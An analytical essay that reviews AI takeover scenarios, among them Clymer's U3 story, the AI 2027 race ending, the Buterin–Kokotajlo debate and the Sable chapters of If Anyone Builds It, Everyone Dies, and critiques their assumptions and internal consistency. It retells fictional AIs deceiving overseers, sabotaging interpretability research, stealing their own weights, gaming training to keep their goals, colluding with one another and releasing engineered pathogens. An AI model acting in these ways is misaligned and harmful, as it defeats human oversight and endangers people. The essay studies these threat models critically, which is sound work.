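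*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps, through which AI agents could hold assets under a human owner. One objection is that this would speed up disempowerment. The paper replies that the gains from automation will flow somewhere either way. An owner would also have good reason to stop an AI from spending the assets on its own goals, and could do so as long as the owner can still tell what the AI is doing.

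Another common reply is that aligned AI would look after the interests of the people it serves, or would solve the whole problem for them. Kulveit answers that solving the technical problem of alignment doesn't settle whose wishes the AI carries out. A powerful AI will probably come from a large company or a government, rather than being a faithful representative that somebody runs in their garage. By then, weaker AI will have been changing that organisation's incentives for years.

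L Rudolf L goes further and imagines AI that obeys people. A thousand people instruct a thousand AI systems, each instruction leaves the person who gave it with more or less power, and over many rounds the people who gain power shape what happens next. The future then depends less on what anybody asked for than on "what propagates fastest". One commenter couldn't see why people needed to understand the world if they had AI that was fully helpful to them. Another argued that many values are compatible with spreading fast, and that spreading slightly faster than everyone else usually brings only a small advantage. L Rudolf L replied that more intelligence should make competition tighter and leave less to spare, but he could see plausible arguments both for endless competition and for a permanent order. The second commenter answered that keeping one's values would take such a tiny share of an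 AI economy's resources that they would survive even fierce competition.

### Whether people would notice and resist

A commenter on Kulveit's post asked why modern societies support many people who neither work nor pay much tax. Others answered that workers care about relatives who can't work, though governments have sometimes killed people they considered a burden. If nobody had useful work, the unemployed would have to rely on the sympathy of owners and officials.

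The oil states that Kulveit and colleagues mention suggest how that might go. These "rentier states" earn their money from resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to help their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That seems wrong for Saudi Arabia, a rich country that spends heavily on its citizens while giving them little political say. The Saudi case looks more like relative disempowerment than the start of a famine, though even Saudi Arabia needs people to staff its police and army.

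People might also struggle to tell when they had lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the AI subtly changes what such a team produces and the team still wins business, important work could come to reflect human values less, even while people appear to be doing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where commanders might give up control in steps too small to detect until it was gone. It also notes that gradual disempowerment is hard to measure because it still lacks a formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the complexity of new laws, but concede that nobody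 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would resist long before the end. He objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes things worse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to film and television writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He imagines lasting conflict between people whose living depends on AI and those it has pushed aside.

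Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent it. This is more convincing for the last stage than for the early ones, when armies and companies still need people and strikes can still hurt them. But Jedlička's historical cases don't prove that resistance would work, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

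He has a better objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently, and he expects them to diverge further. A single country that kept its people fed and could defend itself would be enough to prevent extinction. But the conflicts he expects could kill a great many people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about them.

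## February and April 2025: two stories that end in a plague

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control with no attack. Within three months of its release, two stories appeared in which an AI attacks with engineered diseases. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, from February 2025, the AI kills about 97 per cent of people because it could still lose. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, from April, the AI kills no one until long after it has won, then kills everybody because they are in the way.

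The two stories aren't independent. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his story. The shared weapon is therefore evidence of what one circle of researchers found plausible in early 2025, rather than of separate investigations reaching the same answer.

### An AI that can't afford to wait

Clymer calls his story "my worst nightmare" and doesn't expect AI to progress as fast as it does there. A company named OpenEye trains a model, U3, to do AI research. U3 reasons in strings of numbers that the staff can't read. Training first makes it care about reward. Later it considers its instructions to be trustworthy and ethical, notices conflicts among its values, and keeps revising them until nothing recognisable is left, though Clymer never explains what goals replace them.

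In March 2026, U3 plants malware throughout OpenEye's data centres. This gives it control over the result of every experiment there, and it makes good methods for reading an AI's mind look useless and poor ones look promising. It lets an informant for Israeli intelligence steal a copy of itself, and within months it is also running in Chinese and Russian data centres. It gets onto the internet from a hastily set up Russian server, earns money through remote jobs, trading and scams, and spends it on more computing power.

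U3 worries most about other AI systems, some of which are loyal to their makers. One of these, Claudius, warns officials that U3 is misaligned, but they ignore it because the companies trailing OpenEye have an obvious interest in slowing it down. U3 secretly replaces some of its rivals with imitations that share its goals, but others are too well defended to replace.

U3 could wait for governments and companies to put it in charge of their armies and factories, but people decide slowly and its rivals improve every day. It therefore plans to destroy modern society and then rebuild industry faster than anyone else. Clymer writes that this path is "more violent than it would have liked". Christiano and Greenblatt expected an AI's slight concern for people to fail in situations like this one, where the outcome is still uncertain.

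U3 is also far from industrial self-sufficiency. People outnumber robots by a million to one at this stage, which would mean about 8,000 robots worldwide, so U3 will need people to rebuild whatever it destroys.

### Where the author interrupts

Just before U3 goes to war, Clymer interrupts the story to complain about "the difficulty of writing superhuman characters". He was 22, hadn't studied biology seriously since high school, and was trying to invent a winning plan for something far cleverer than himself. He worried that any expert would see that his superintelligence had been imagined by a young programmer on a Sunday afternoon.

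He was also not very motivated to invent a plan, because the ending seemed obvious to him. U3 thought a hundred times as fast as people and controlled a good share of the world's AI hardware. But he disliked relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps", a play on the "God of the gaps" used to explain whatever science can't. Part of him refused to believe in the ending until he could picture it, so he continued, warning that his guesses were "probably wildly off". He asked readers who thought the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond better, to remember that U3 was much more capable than he was.

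The admission is honest, but it also protects the plot from criticism. If every flaw in the plan is Clymer's and a real superintelligence would find a better plan, then this one can't count as evidence for or against the ending. A reader who doubted that an AI could defeat humanity gets no proof that it could, but does get a list of problems that any such AI would have to solve, including how to survive retaliation and who would do the physical work.

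### A war, a plague and glass domes

U3 needs a war first because disease wouldn't reach the crews of nuclear submarines or pilots in sealed shelters, who could bomb its bases. It forges evidence that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan in three months, and convinces China's leaders that the United States is about to attack their AI supply chain. In July 2026, U3 imitates a commander's voice, gives the correct codes and orders an American warship near Taiwan to strike a Chinese base. The strike surprises the president, but he decides not to admit a mistake, and Congress authorises force. Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but suspicious officials on both sides hold back.

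Meanwhile, U3 has developed several pathogens through front companies whose employees think they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Some are a form of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. People and crops have no defences against them. Researchers in 2024 had thought mirror life was at least a decade away, but U3 creates it in about four months. Clymer accepts that many experiments take days however fast an AI thinks, so he has U3 run most of its tests in simulation. This assumes that the simulations are accurate enough to replace years of laboratory work, and titotal raised the same doubt about Yudkowsky's nanomachines.

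After the release, hospitals in 30 cities report hundreds of patients with unexplained fatal illnesses, and thousands the next day. The United States and China arrange an emergency treaty. Lockdowns fail, crops rot, and families hide in basements with paper towels stuffed under the doors. Clymer describes all this in about 280 words, most of them about panic and disorder. Later he says that 20 per cent of people are dead and that the figure should reach 50 per cent in another two weeks. The next section opens in January 2027 with only 3 per cent alive, or about 250 million people at today's population. He doesn't describe the deaths in between or say how many were from disease, hunger or war.

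The dates also contradict each other. The war starts in July 2026, yet the outbreak comes "only two weeks after" in June 2026. June is almost certainly the mistake, because U3 starts preparing in March and needs about four months, and the survivors later go over every day before September 2026 looking for something that might have saved them. An outbreak in late July or early August would fit both details. Even with that correction, an earlier passage describes robots as an occasional curiosity in California in August, when the plague should have been people's main concern. These mistakes don't affect the argument, but they suggest that nobody checked this chronology as carefully as the *AI 2027* team checked theirs.

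U3 has built hidden bases on every major continent. It has found criminal gangs and cult leaders it can manipulate, and has vaccinated them or sent them protective suits. Once society collapses, it invites them to join it and "build a better world". The recruits make radios, cameras, vaccines and more suits while U3 watches everything they do, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears overnight. U3 then offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders, and Russia accepts. The United States and China respond by firing nuclear missiles at Russian cities and their remaining conventional missiles at U3's bases, many of which are decoys. The old armies can't replace lost equipment because the people who knew how to make it are dead or in hiding.

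By January 2027, U3's human soldiers are driving through empty towns and collecting starving survivors. They explain that other AI systems with colder goals would otherwise have done the same, which Clymer calls "a partial truth". U3 is building nuclear power stations by 2029, and by 2031 robots outnumber human workers. U3 could now kill the survivors, but it still has "a grain of morality", and keeping them alive and happy now takes few resources. It builds them large glass domes with gardens and charming robot servants, which protect them from the contaminated biosphere and the rising heat. Some learn to enjoy themselves again, while others feel they are living in a retirement home or a zoo.

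The ending therefore leaves humanity permanently disempowered but not extinct. It also shows how an AI could kill billions of people and then look after the survivors without changing its values. Sparing people in 2026 might have made the AI lose the war, but by 2031 it could spare them while giving up almost nothing.

One reader objected that 3 per cent of humanity couldn't maintain all the industry U3 needs, so it would soon stop working. There are enough survivors by number, since even Lee's estimate was only tens of millions. But Lee meant people who could run a modern industrial economy, and these survivors are hungry, scattered and alive mainly because they found ways to filter their air. The electricity supply is harder to explain, because Clymer's list of what the bases contain includes batteries and AI hardware but no power stations. It is unclear what powers U3's computers between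 the collapse of the grid in 2026 and the new reactors of 2029.

### What Agent-4 wants

*AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It spends far more time than Clymer's story on how the AI gets its goals. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training is meant to make it honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the graders can't tell whether it is honest or only appears to be. So Agent-4 learns whatever gets the best scores. It treats the company's rules as a chief executive might treat regulations, complying where necessary and imagining a time without them.

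Agent-4's strongest drives are ordinary working habits, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly and not wasting computing power. Training also rewards curiosity and gaining knowledge and power. A single copy doesn't mind when the company shuts it down, because this happens all the time, but the 300,000 copies together try to survive and grow. AI 2027 compares them to a human organisation, which can do more of what its members want if it lasts, and which competitors may push aside if it doesn't try to survive and grow.

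*AI 2027* compares Agent-4's lack of concern for people to most people's attitude to insects. This indifference explains why Agent-4 wouldn't hesitate to kill, but it doesn't by itself lead to extinction. People kill insects that get into their houses and fields, and ignore far more elsewhere. An indifferent AI would kill everybody only if it eventually wanted to use all the places where people live.

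Agent-4's conduct makes OpenBrain's safety researchers suspicious, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company managers and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using the system, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The "race" ending follows from this vote.

Agent-4's job is to design its successor, so it now faces its own alignment problem. Its many drives conflict, and it can't easily tell its real goals from mere habits. It postpones the question by giving Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can keep growing however it later decides to. When people ask about the design, Agent-4 pretends the research is too complicated for them.

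### How people hand over control

Agent-5 takes over OpenBrain and the American government mainly through office politics. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. According to the story, the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many important people already want to believe it is safe. Agent-5 has read the company's messages, knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that none appears. It gives members of Congress and generals excellent but slightly biased advice, and trades favours among them. Soon, losing it would feel to them as bad as being without a laptop and abandoned by their best friend.

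In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after showing that it would always refuse malicious requests. A footnote in *AI 2027* confirms this. The company has guarded against human misuse but not against the AI itself. Many people lose their jobs, but tax revenue grows so fast that governments can pay them generously, and most are happy with the change. People who warned about AI become a joke because none of the disasters they predicted has happened.

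The AI gets its factories through an arms race. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI persuades its own government of the same about America. Both armed forces reduce human control over their weapons. Both countries also create special economic zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Displaced workers move there for high salaries and build factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and glasses. AI 2027 compares this to car makers switching to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, except that most of the new factories make equipment for more factories.

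By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. AI 2027 argues that their economy could double in about a year by itself, and faster while it can still buy from the human economy, since a car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. If robot output doubled only once a year, though, the zones would have made a little over 30 million more robots by mid-2030, or about one for every 250 people. This seems far too few to fill large parts of the ocean with industry, as they have by then. The story therefore needs growth to speed up a good deal in 2029, which AI 2027 considers possible because plants and insects can double in weeks.

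Readers questioned this part when the team took questions on Astral Codex Ten. One found the events up to 2027 much more believable than those that followed. In the scenario, making advanced chips remains slow and difficult, but similar obstacles seem to disappear for robots, weapons and medicine around the start of 2028. Another reader agreed that the need for physical trial and error was one of the best objections. This reader thought a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann directing robots day and night might achieve a great deal, but doubted that governments and companies would let them work so freely by 2028.

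### The two AIs merge

China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ, but both prefer a deal to a war, so they secretly agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries would replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish, but its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. The governments accept, and the United States replaces its old systems in a public ceremony under international inspection.

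Ngo had asked Christiano why separate AI systems would turn on people together, and Karnofsky left much the same question for later. *AI 2027* answers that an AI able to give a successor exact goals can build one that is bound to obey a treaty. As each side installs the new system, more of its infrastructure searches for hidden data centres that break the agreement, so neither side has to trust the other. This answer depends on the AIs having solved the alignment problem for themselves while people still haven't.

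By late 2029, governments and the media depend so completely on AI that leaders only appear to lead. Everyone knows the machines could easily defeat humanity. But diseases and poverty are disappearing, weeks go by without any treachery, and most people conclude that the AI is on their side.

### Fifty-seven words

In early 2030 the robot economy fills its zones and gets permission to expand into places where people live. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining people are too much of an impediment. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines.

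*AI 2027* describes the killing in 57 words, from the AI's decision to the drones, or 71 with the next sentence, on brain scans. It names no victims, and nobody has time to respond. The story gives pages of detail on company politics and chip supplies, but says almost nothing about how the weapons infect people on every continent without anybody noticing. Its main explanation is that the AI has come to control governments, laboratories and armies over the preceding three years.

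Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". A footnote in *AI 2027* reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." Greenblatt's definition counts unwanted copying as death, so by that definition the victims did die. The scenario never shows anyone being revived, and by 2035 only the scans and genomes are left of humanity.

The Earth is then covered with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders, and robots have spread through the solar system. Bioengineered creatures, related to people roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices and excitedly approve of everything they see on their screens, which satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 picked up in training. The creatures resemble the optimised replacement for humanity that Soares expected. Agent-4's Chinese counterpart also gets its share of this utopia,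 but "AI 2027" doesn't describe its tastes because they didn't seem important.

According to another footnote, Agent-4 could preserve the Earth if it considered the planet special, and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. This weakens the motive for the killing, because an AI with access to those resources would gain very little from the land people occupy, as Christiano and Greenblatt had argued about AI in general. The ending therefore depends on Agent-4 having almost no concern for people. Lifland had little confidence in the team's specific guess about its goals.

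| | Clymer | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who dies | About 97 per cent of people by January 2027; the rest live on in domes | Everyone, in mid-2030; brain scans remain |
| By what means | Engineered diseases, hunger and war | Engineered diseases, then drones |
| Before or after self-sufficiency | Before; human helpers work for the AI until about 2031 | After, or nearly so; robots already run a vast economy |
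| What the AI wants | To beat rival AI systems; its final goals are unclear, with some remaining concern for people | Research, knowledge, influence and survival |
| Main missing step | How its computers and industry survive the collapse | Why it needs the land, and how nobody detects the weapons |

### Would defences improve too?

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the best-known objection to these 57 words, *My response to AI 2027*. He sets aside whether superintelligence could arrive so soon and whether it would be dangerous by default. He argues that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously more powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet the scenario's own chart shows medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks people in such a world would also have much better protection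 against disease.

He begins with technology that already exists or is under development. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that warned people as soon as they were infected might cut it to a third of that, and stronger immune defences might cut what remained by a third. Together, these would make transmission about 18 times lower, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. Constant monitoring of the environment for unknown viruses would also make it hard for any disease to infect the whole world unnoticed. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

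Buterin thinks a real chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that people would escape an attack unharmed. He also accepts that his medical arguments don't cover mirror life or tiny killer drones, but he doubts that either would bring the AI a sudden, clean victory. In Clymer's story, mirror life leads to a long and destructive war, so this part of the critique does little to weaken it. U3 also attacks within months, before anyone could rebuild the world's ventilation.

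The defences work only if local authorities run them without taking orders from Consensus-1, the AI can't simply hack them, and people still want to be defended. Buterin thinks all three are possible. He expects AI to favour defenders in computer security eventually, because developers could use it to find every serious bug before releasing their software. Against persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI systems, slightly less capable than the persuader but loyal to them. He concludes that governments should slow the development of superintelligence and avoid relying entirely on one supposedly friendly AI.

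Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly superintelligence and its company could defeat any particular weapon with careful preparation. But in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only superintelligences are misaligned, and they have used their lead to absorb or outcompete possible rivals. They would design the filters, the tests and the loyal personal assistants, and could quietly make sure that none of these worked against them. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion and added that the AI would probably choose a better method of killing than any human critic had considered.

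Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, doubted that the sabotage would be so easy. He argued that OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask human experts for the best 50 defensive projects and compare these with the AI's list. If the AI had left out an obviously good idea, they would have evidence against it and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. He argued that outsiders today can't easily prove an AI company is acting in bad faith when it ignores their best proposals. Lukas Finnveden replied that a whole workforce has more influence over its AI than a few charities have over a company. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose entire staff distrusted its AI would be in a different situation from the one he had in mind.

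They also disagreed about how close a friendly competitor would have to be. Kokotajlo feared a six-month lead would be too much to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by longer than that. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, because the misaligned AI would need years to build its factories and robots.

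Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing than Buterin's about the race ending as written. By 2030 in the story, no capable AI is on people's side, and no human institution can act independently. Deterrence wouldn't help much either, since survivors of a partly failed attack would face the same drones as the sailors and people in bunkers. Buterin's critique is stronger when applied to the events before the ending. If even one competent AI stays loyal to people and has a few years to work, the hostile AI can't count on meeting as little resistance as it does in the story's 57-word account.

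Kokotajlo also conceded that the killing itself would probably not happen as written. He suspected that real events would be "a lot less... clean" and could imagine "a messy war" instead of a single biological strike. The team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He still thought people would probably lose, because the AI would be more skilled and would also have the stronger position. The team had presented the scenario as its best guess, but for the last step, that now seems to mean a best guess about who wins, with a simplified account of how. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version, ending in about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who built the defences in time.

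### What the authors have said since

Most of the authors' later corrections to *AI 2027* concern the date. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo then pushed his forecast later, as the Irish Examiner reported in January 2026 in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The newspaper summarised the race ending as one in which AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels. This fairly describes the immediate motive but leaves out the three years of preparation.

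In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI, Kokotajlo put more emphasis on humans no longer being useful. "Whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans," he said. He also said that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of a few systems, about ten minds would decide almost everything, and nobody yet knew how to choose those minds' values. This danger doesn't depend on a plague, and it applies whether human rulers control the AI or the AI controls itself.

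The team published a different scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research and check that each side complies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario's six writers, who include Kokotajlo and Larsen, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

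Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe Plan A as a proposal rather than a prediction in their Effective Altruism Forum summary of a podcast interview that Kokotajlo recorded later that month. Kokotajlo still thought that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, as the summary is titled, describes *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. On that reading, even the slowdown ending is a kind of failure, because a small committee ends up controlling the most powerful AI. *AI 2027*'s authors had already written in 2025 that they didn't recommend that ending.

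In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind both scenarios, published proposals for American regulation and another update to its timelines. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified before the US Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management.

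## September 2025: the ending of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The three middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025, tell the story of an AI called Sable. It uses a disease to make people depend on it, keeps enough of them alive to run its machines, and causes human extinction only after it has become superintelligent. People die both before and after Sable can manage without them. In Clymer's story, most people die before the AI reaches that point, while in *AI 2027* nobody dies until it does.

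### An AI that can't yet improve itself

A company called Galvanic has trained an AI, Sable, to reason in strings of numbers, keep long-term memories and think better the more machines it runs on. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable spends part of the night learning to think better, and its thoughts drift into a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems don't recognise. It realises that it could accomplish more if it escaped. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on the thoughts that produce right answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while it solves the problems. The training then builds Sable's plan into every later copy.

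Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies start to cooperate. They steal the file that contains Sable and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips of their own.

Sable wants to make itself smarter immediately, but it faces the same alignment problem as its makers. More training might change its goals, and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. After about five months of gathering money, followers, robots and access to laboratories, it starts to worry mainly about rival AI. It can sabotage other companies, but some military laboratories keep their computers off outside networks. Sable therefore looks for a way to weaken people's control over the world without wrecking the power stations and data centres it runs on.

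### A disease whose cure runs on Sable

In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that Sable avoids releasing a disease that would kill everyone because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It wants one that lets it choose whom to save, much like the plague and vaccine that Lifland described to Filan.

Sable designs the virus with a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine and only follows orders. The virus gets out of an institute in San Francisco, where a researcher believed he was making something that would cure several diseases. Infected people have a light cold or notice nothing. About a month later they develop, on average, twelve kinds of cancer. The virus has spread around the world by the time the authorities understand what has happened. Existing drugs treat only eight of the cancers, and the drugs are in short supply.

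Galvanic has released a smaller model, Sable-mini, to the public, and Sable has secretly replaced it with its own design. Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after analysing a patient's genome for an hour. At that speed, a million copies running nonstop would need about 11 months to analyse the genomes of eight billion patients. People therefore devote every suitable chip in the world to running Sable-mini, and researchers halve the time per patient within a week.

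After six months, about 800 million people, or 10 per cent of the world's population, have died. AI researchers have suffered especially heavy losses because many were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. So many jobs are empty that nobody resists automation any more. A year later, the cancers come back despite treatment. Factories begin to make humanoid robots to replace dead workers, and they make more as more people die. Yudkowsky and Soares then address the reader directly, writing that after another year your AI doctor tells you that you have cancer.

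In Alexander's slightly different account of the later waves, the virus keeps mutating and society constantly needs new cures, which it can just about keep up with if it puts AI to work everywhere as fast as possible. In both accounts, people have an excellent reason to build their own replacements faster, and they keep the power on while they do it. This makes Sable's plan more believable than the one in Clymer's story, where the AI wrecks the industry it needs.

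But Sable has to get the death rate about right. If the disease killed too many people too quickly, the data centres would fail, and if it killed too few, companies and governments might never hand over so much work. Sable, which isn't yet a superintelligence, would have to predict how a new virus will behave in billions of people and how every large country will react.

### How the last people die

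Three years after the overnight run, a shrinking human population still maintains the infrastructure alongside the androids. Sable then figures out how its own mind works, so it can finally write a smarter version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. The smarter version can do the same, and Sable soon becomes a superintelligence.

Within about a week, the AI develops artificial versions of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells. These can make much stronger materials than natural ribosomes can, and they lead to tiny machines that copy themselves using common elements in the air. The number of machines might double every hour. At that rate, with enough energy and raw materials, one gram would become about 17 tonnes after a day and 280 million tonnes after two.

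The machines resemble those in Yudkowsky's 2022 example, but here they arrive after Sable has taken control of the world. If they took decades to develop instead of a week, Sable would still be in control, and extinction would come later. In Alexander's summary, Sable can stop relying on people once it has either enough androids and automated factories or nanotechnology. Lee, who expects self-sufficiency to take decades, would presumably object that three years is far too short to build enough androids. Sable could then become independent only through nanotechnology.

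Up to this point, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a single course of events, although they often list several ways Sable might have managed a particular step, such as stealing its own file or paying for chips. But they don't settle on what kills the remaining people. They think the superintelligence would probably do it deliberately, and the technologies they discuss for this chapter include a poison and drones smaller than insects. They also describe ways people could die without anyone intending it. Fusion power stations multiply until the hardest problem is getting rid of the heat, so the superintelligence lets the planet warm and boils the oceans to cool its machines. Anybody who survived that would die when solar collectors destroyed the crops, or when a swarm of panels around the sun blocked the light. Soares had already used some of these arguments in his 2023 post.

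The superintelligence turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and space probes. The probes travel to other stars and take those apart too, and alien life there may die before it can develop a civilisation. Very distant aliens might have superintelligences that share their values. Those aliens would survive, but galaxies that an AI from Earth had already claimed would block their way, and they would wish that humans had never existed.

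Because the disease and the final extinction happen at different stages, the five questions have two sets of answers:

| | The disease | The final extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Who dies | About 10 per cent of people in six months, and more in later waves | Everyone |
| By what means | Cancers caused by an engineered virus | Left open: deliberate killing, heat, loss of crops or loss of sunlight |
| Before or after self-sufficiency | Before; people still maintain the data centres | After; machines can do everything |
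| What the AI wants | More chips and robots, and less human control | Knowledge, skill and resources, for strange purposes that the story leaves vague |
| Main missing step | How Sable keeps the death rate within the range it needs | Why it wouldn't shelter anyone |

### Predicting the end without the path

In *Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice in a story may seem plausible, they explain, but after a few choices the whole path becomes very unlikely. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. They argue that an outcome can still be more predictable than the path to it, because many paths may lead to it.

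*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes humanity's defeat by a superintelligence as an "easy call". The coda to the story supports this with the usual chess comparison, in which the program Stockfish is certain to win. According to the book, the story's one real prediction is that humanity has no chance against a superintelligence if companies and countries keep racing to build one.

*Why did you pick this setup?* adds that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one, but there was no room for them. It suggests three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning makes AI far more capable. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is never a breakthrough. AI gradually spreads through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and on an ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point where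 AI systems working together could push people aside.

They also think the true future will be full of odd details that no reader would accept in fiction, so they describe their version as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". For the same reason, they slowed the story down. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from the start of the first chapter to the superintelligence of the last.

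Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim for the final chapter. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call it their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They accept that the individual technologies are speculative, but consider it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits, whatever those turn out to be. This guess is about what machines could eventually do and doesn't show how likely Sable is to get that far.

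Offering several options at each step helps the book's case, as long as the options can fail separately. If Sable has five independent ways to steal its own file, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, it has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. But if Galvanic caught Sable plotting before the theft, all five would fail together. The causes of extinction at the end aren't independent either, because an AI that cared enough to put people in shelters could protect them from the boiling oceans, the ruined crops and the darkened sun.

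The chess comparison has a related weakness. It supports the claim that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that losing would mean extinction. That depends on what the superintelligence wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be surprised that readers find such gaps. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, hopeful stories assume an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They add that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

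### What Sable wants

Sable doesn't hate people, and Yudkowsky and Soares never give it a grand purpose. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, they quote the habits it picked up in training, which include pursuing knowledge and skill, probing the boundaries of every problem, and a tendency "To never waste a scarce resource." They add that Sable doesn't enjoy learning as a person might. Training a system to succeed gives it drives that, from the outside, look like wanting, and these grow into preferences that nobody intended.

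The book mainly compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and so gave humans a taste for sweetness, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to end up just as far from what its makers trained it for.

Alexander retells another example from the book, a chatbot called Mink whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with it all day and express delight. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and makes its own. With another, it finds meaningless strings of text even more satisfying than conversation. In the last version, it likes its partners to be angry.

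Yudkowsky and Soares use Mink to show that nobody could guess an AI's final goals from its training. But that makes the ending less certain, because the people in the first version are miserable but alive. If goals are so unpredictable, it is easier to predict that people won't like the result than that they will all be dead. Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any possible goals would be best served by keeping humans around, since a capable enough AI could make something that suited it better.

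Soares repeated his 2023 argument about resources on the Clearer Thinking podcast to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to people who have nothing against orangutans but destroy their habitat because they want the land. But orangutans still exist, partly because some people protect them, which is the kind of slight concern that Christiano and Greenblatt had in mind. Carlsmith's response to the book also questioned whether strange motives are necessarily deadly.

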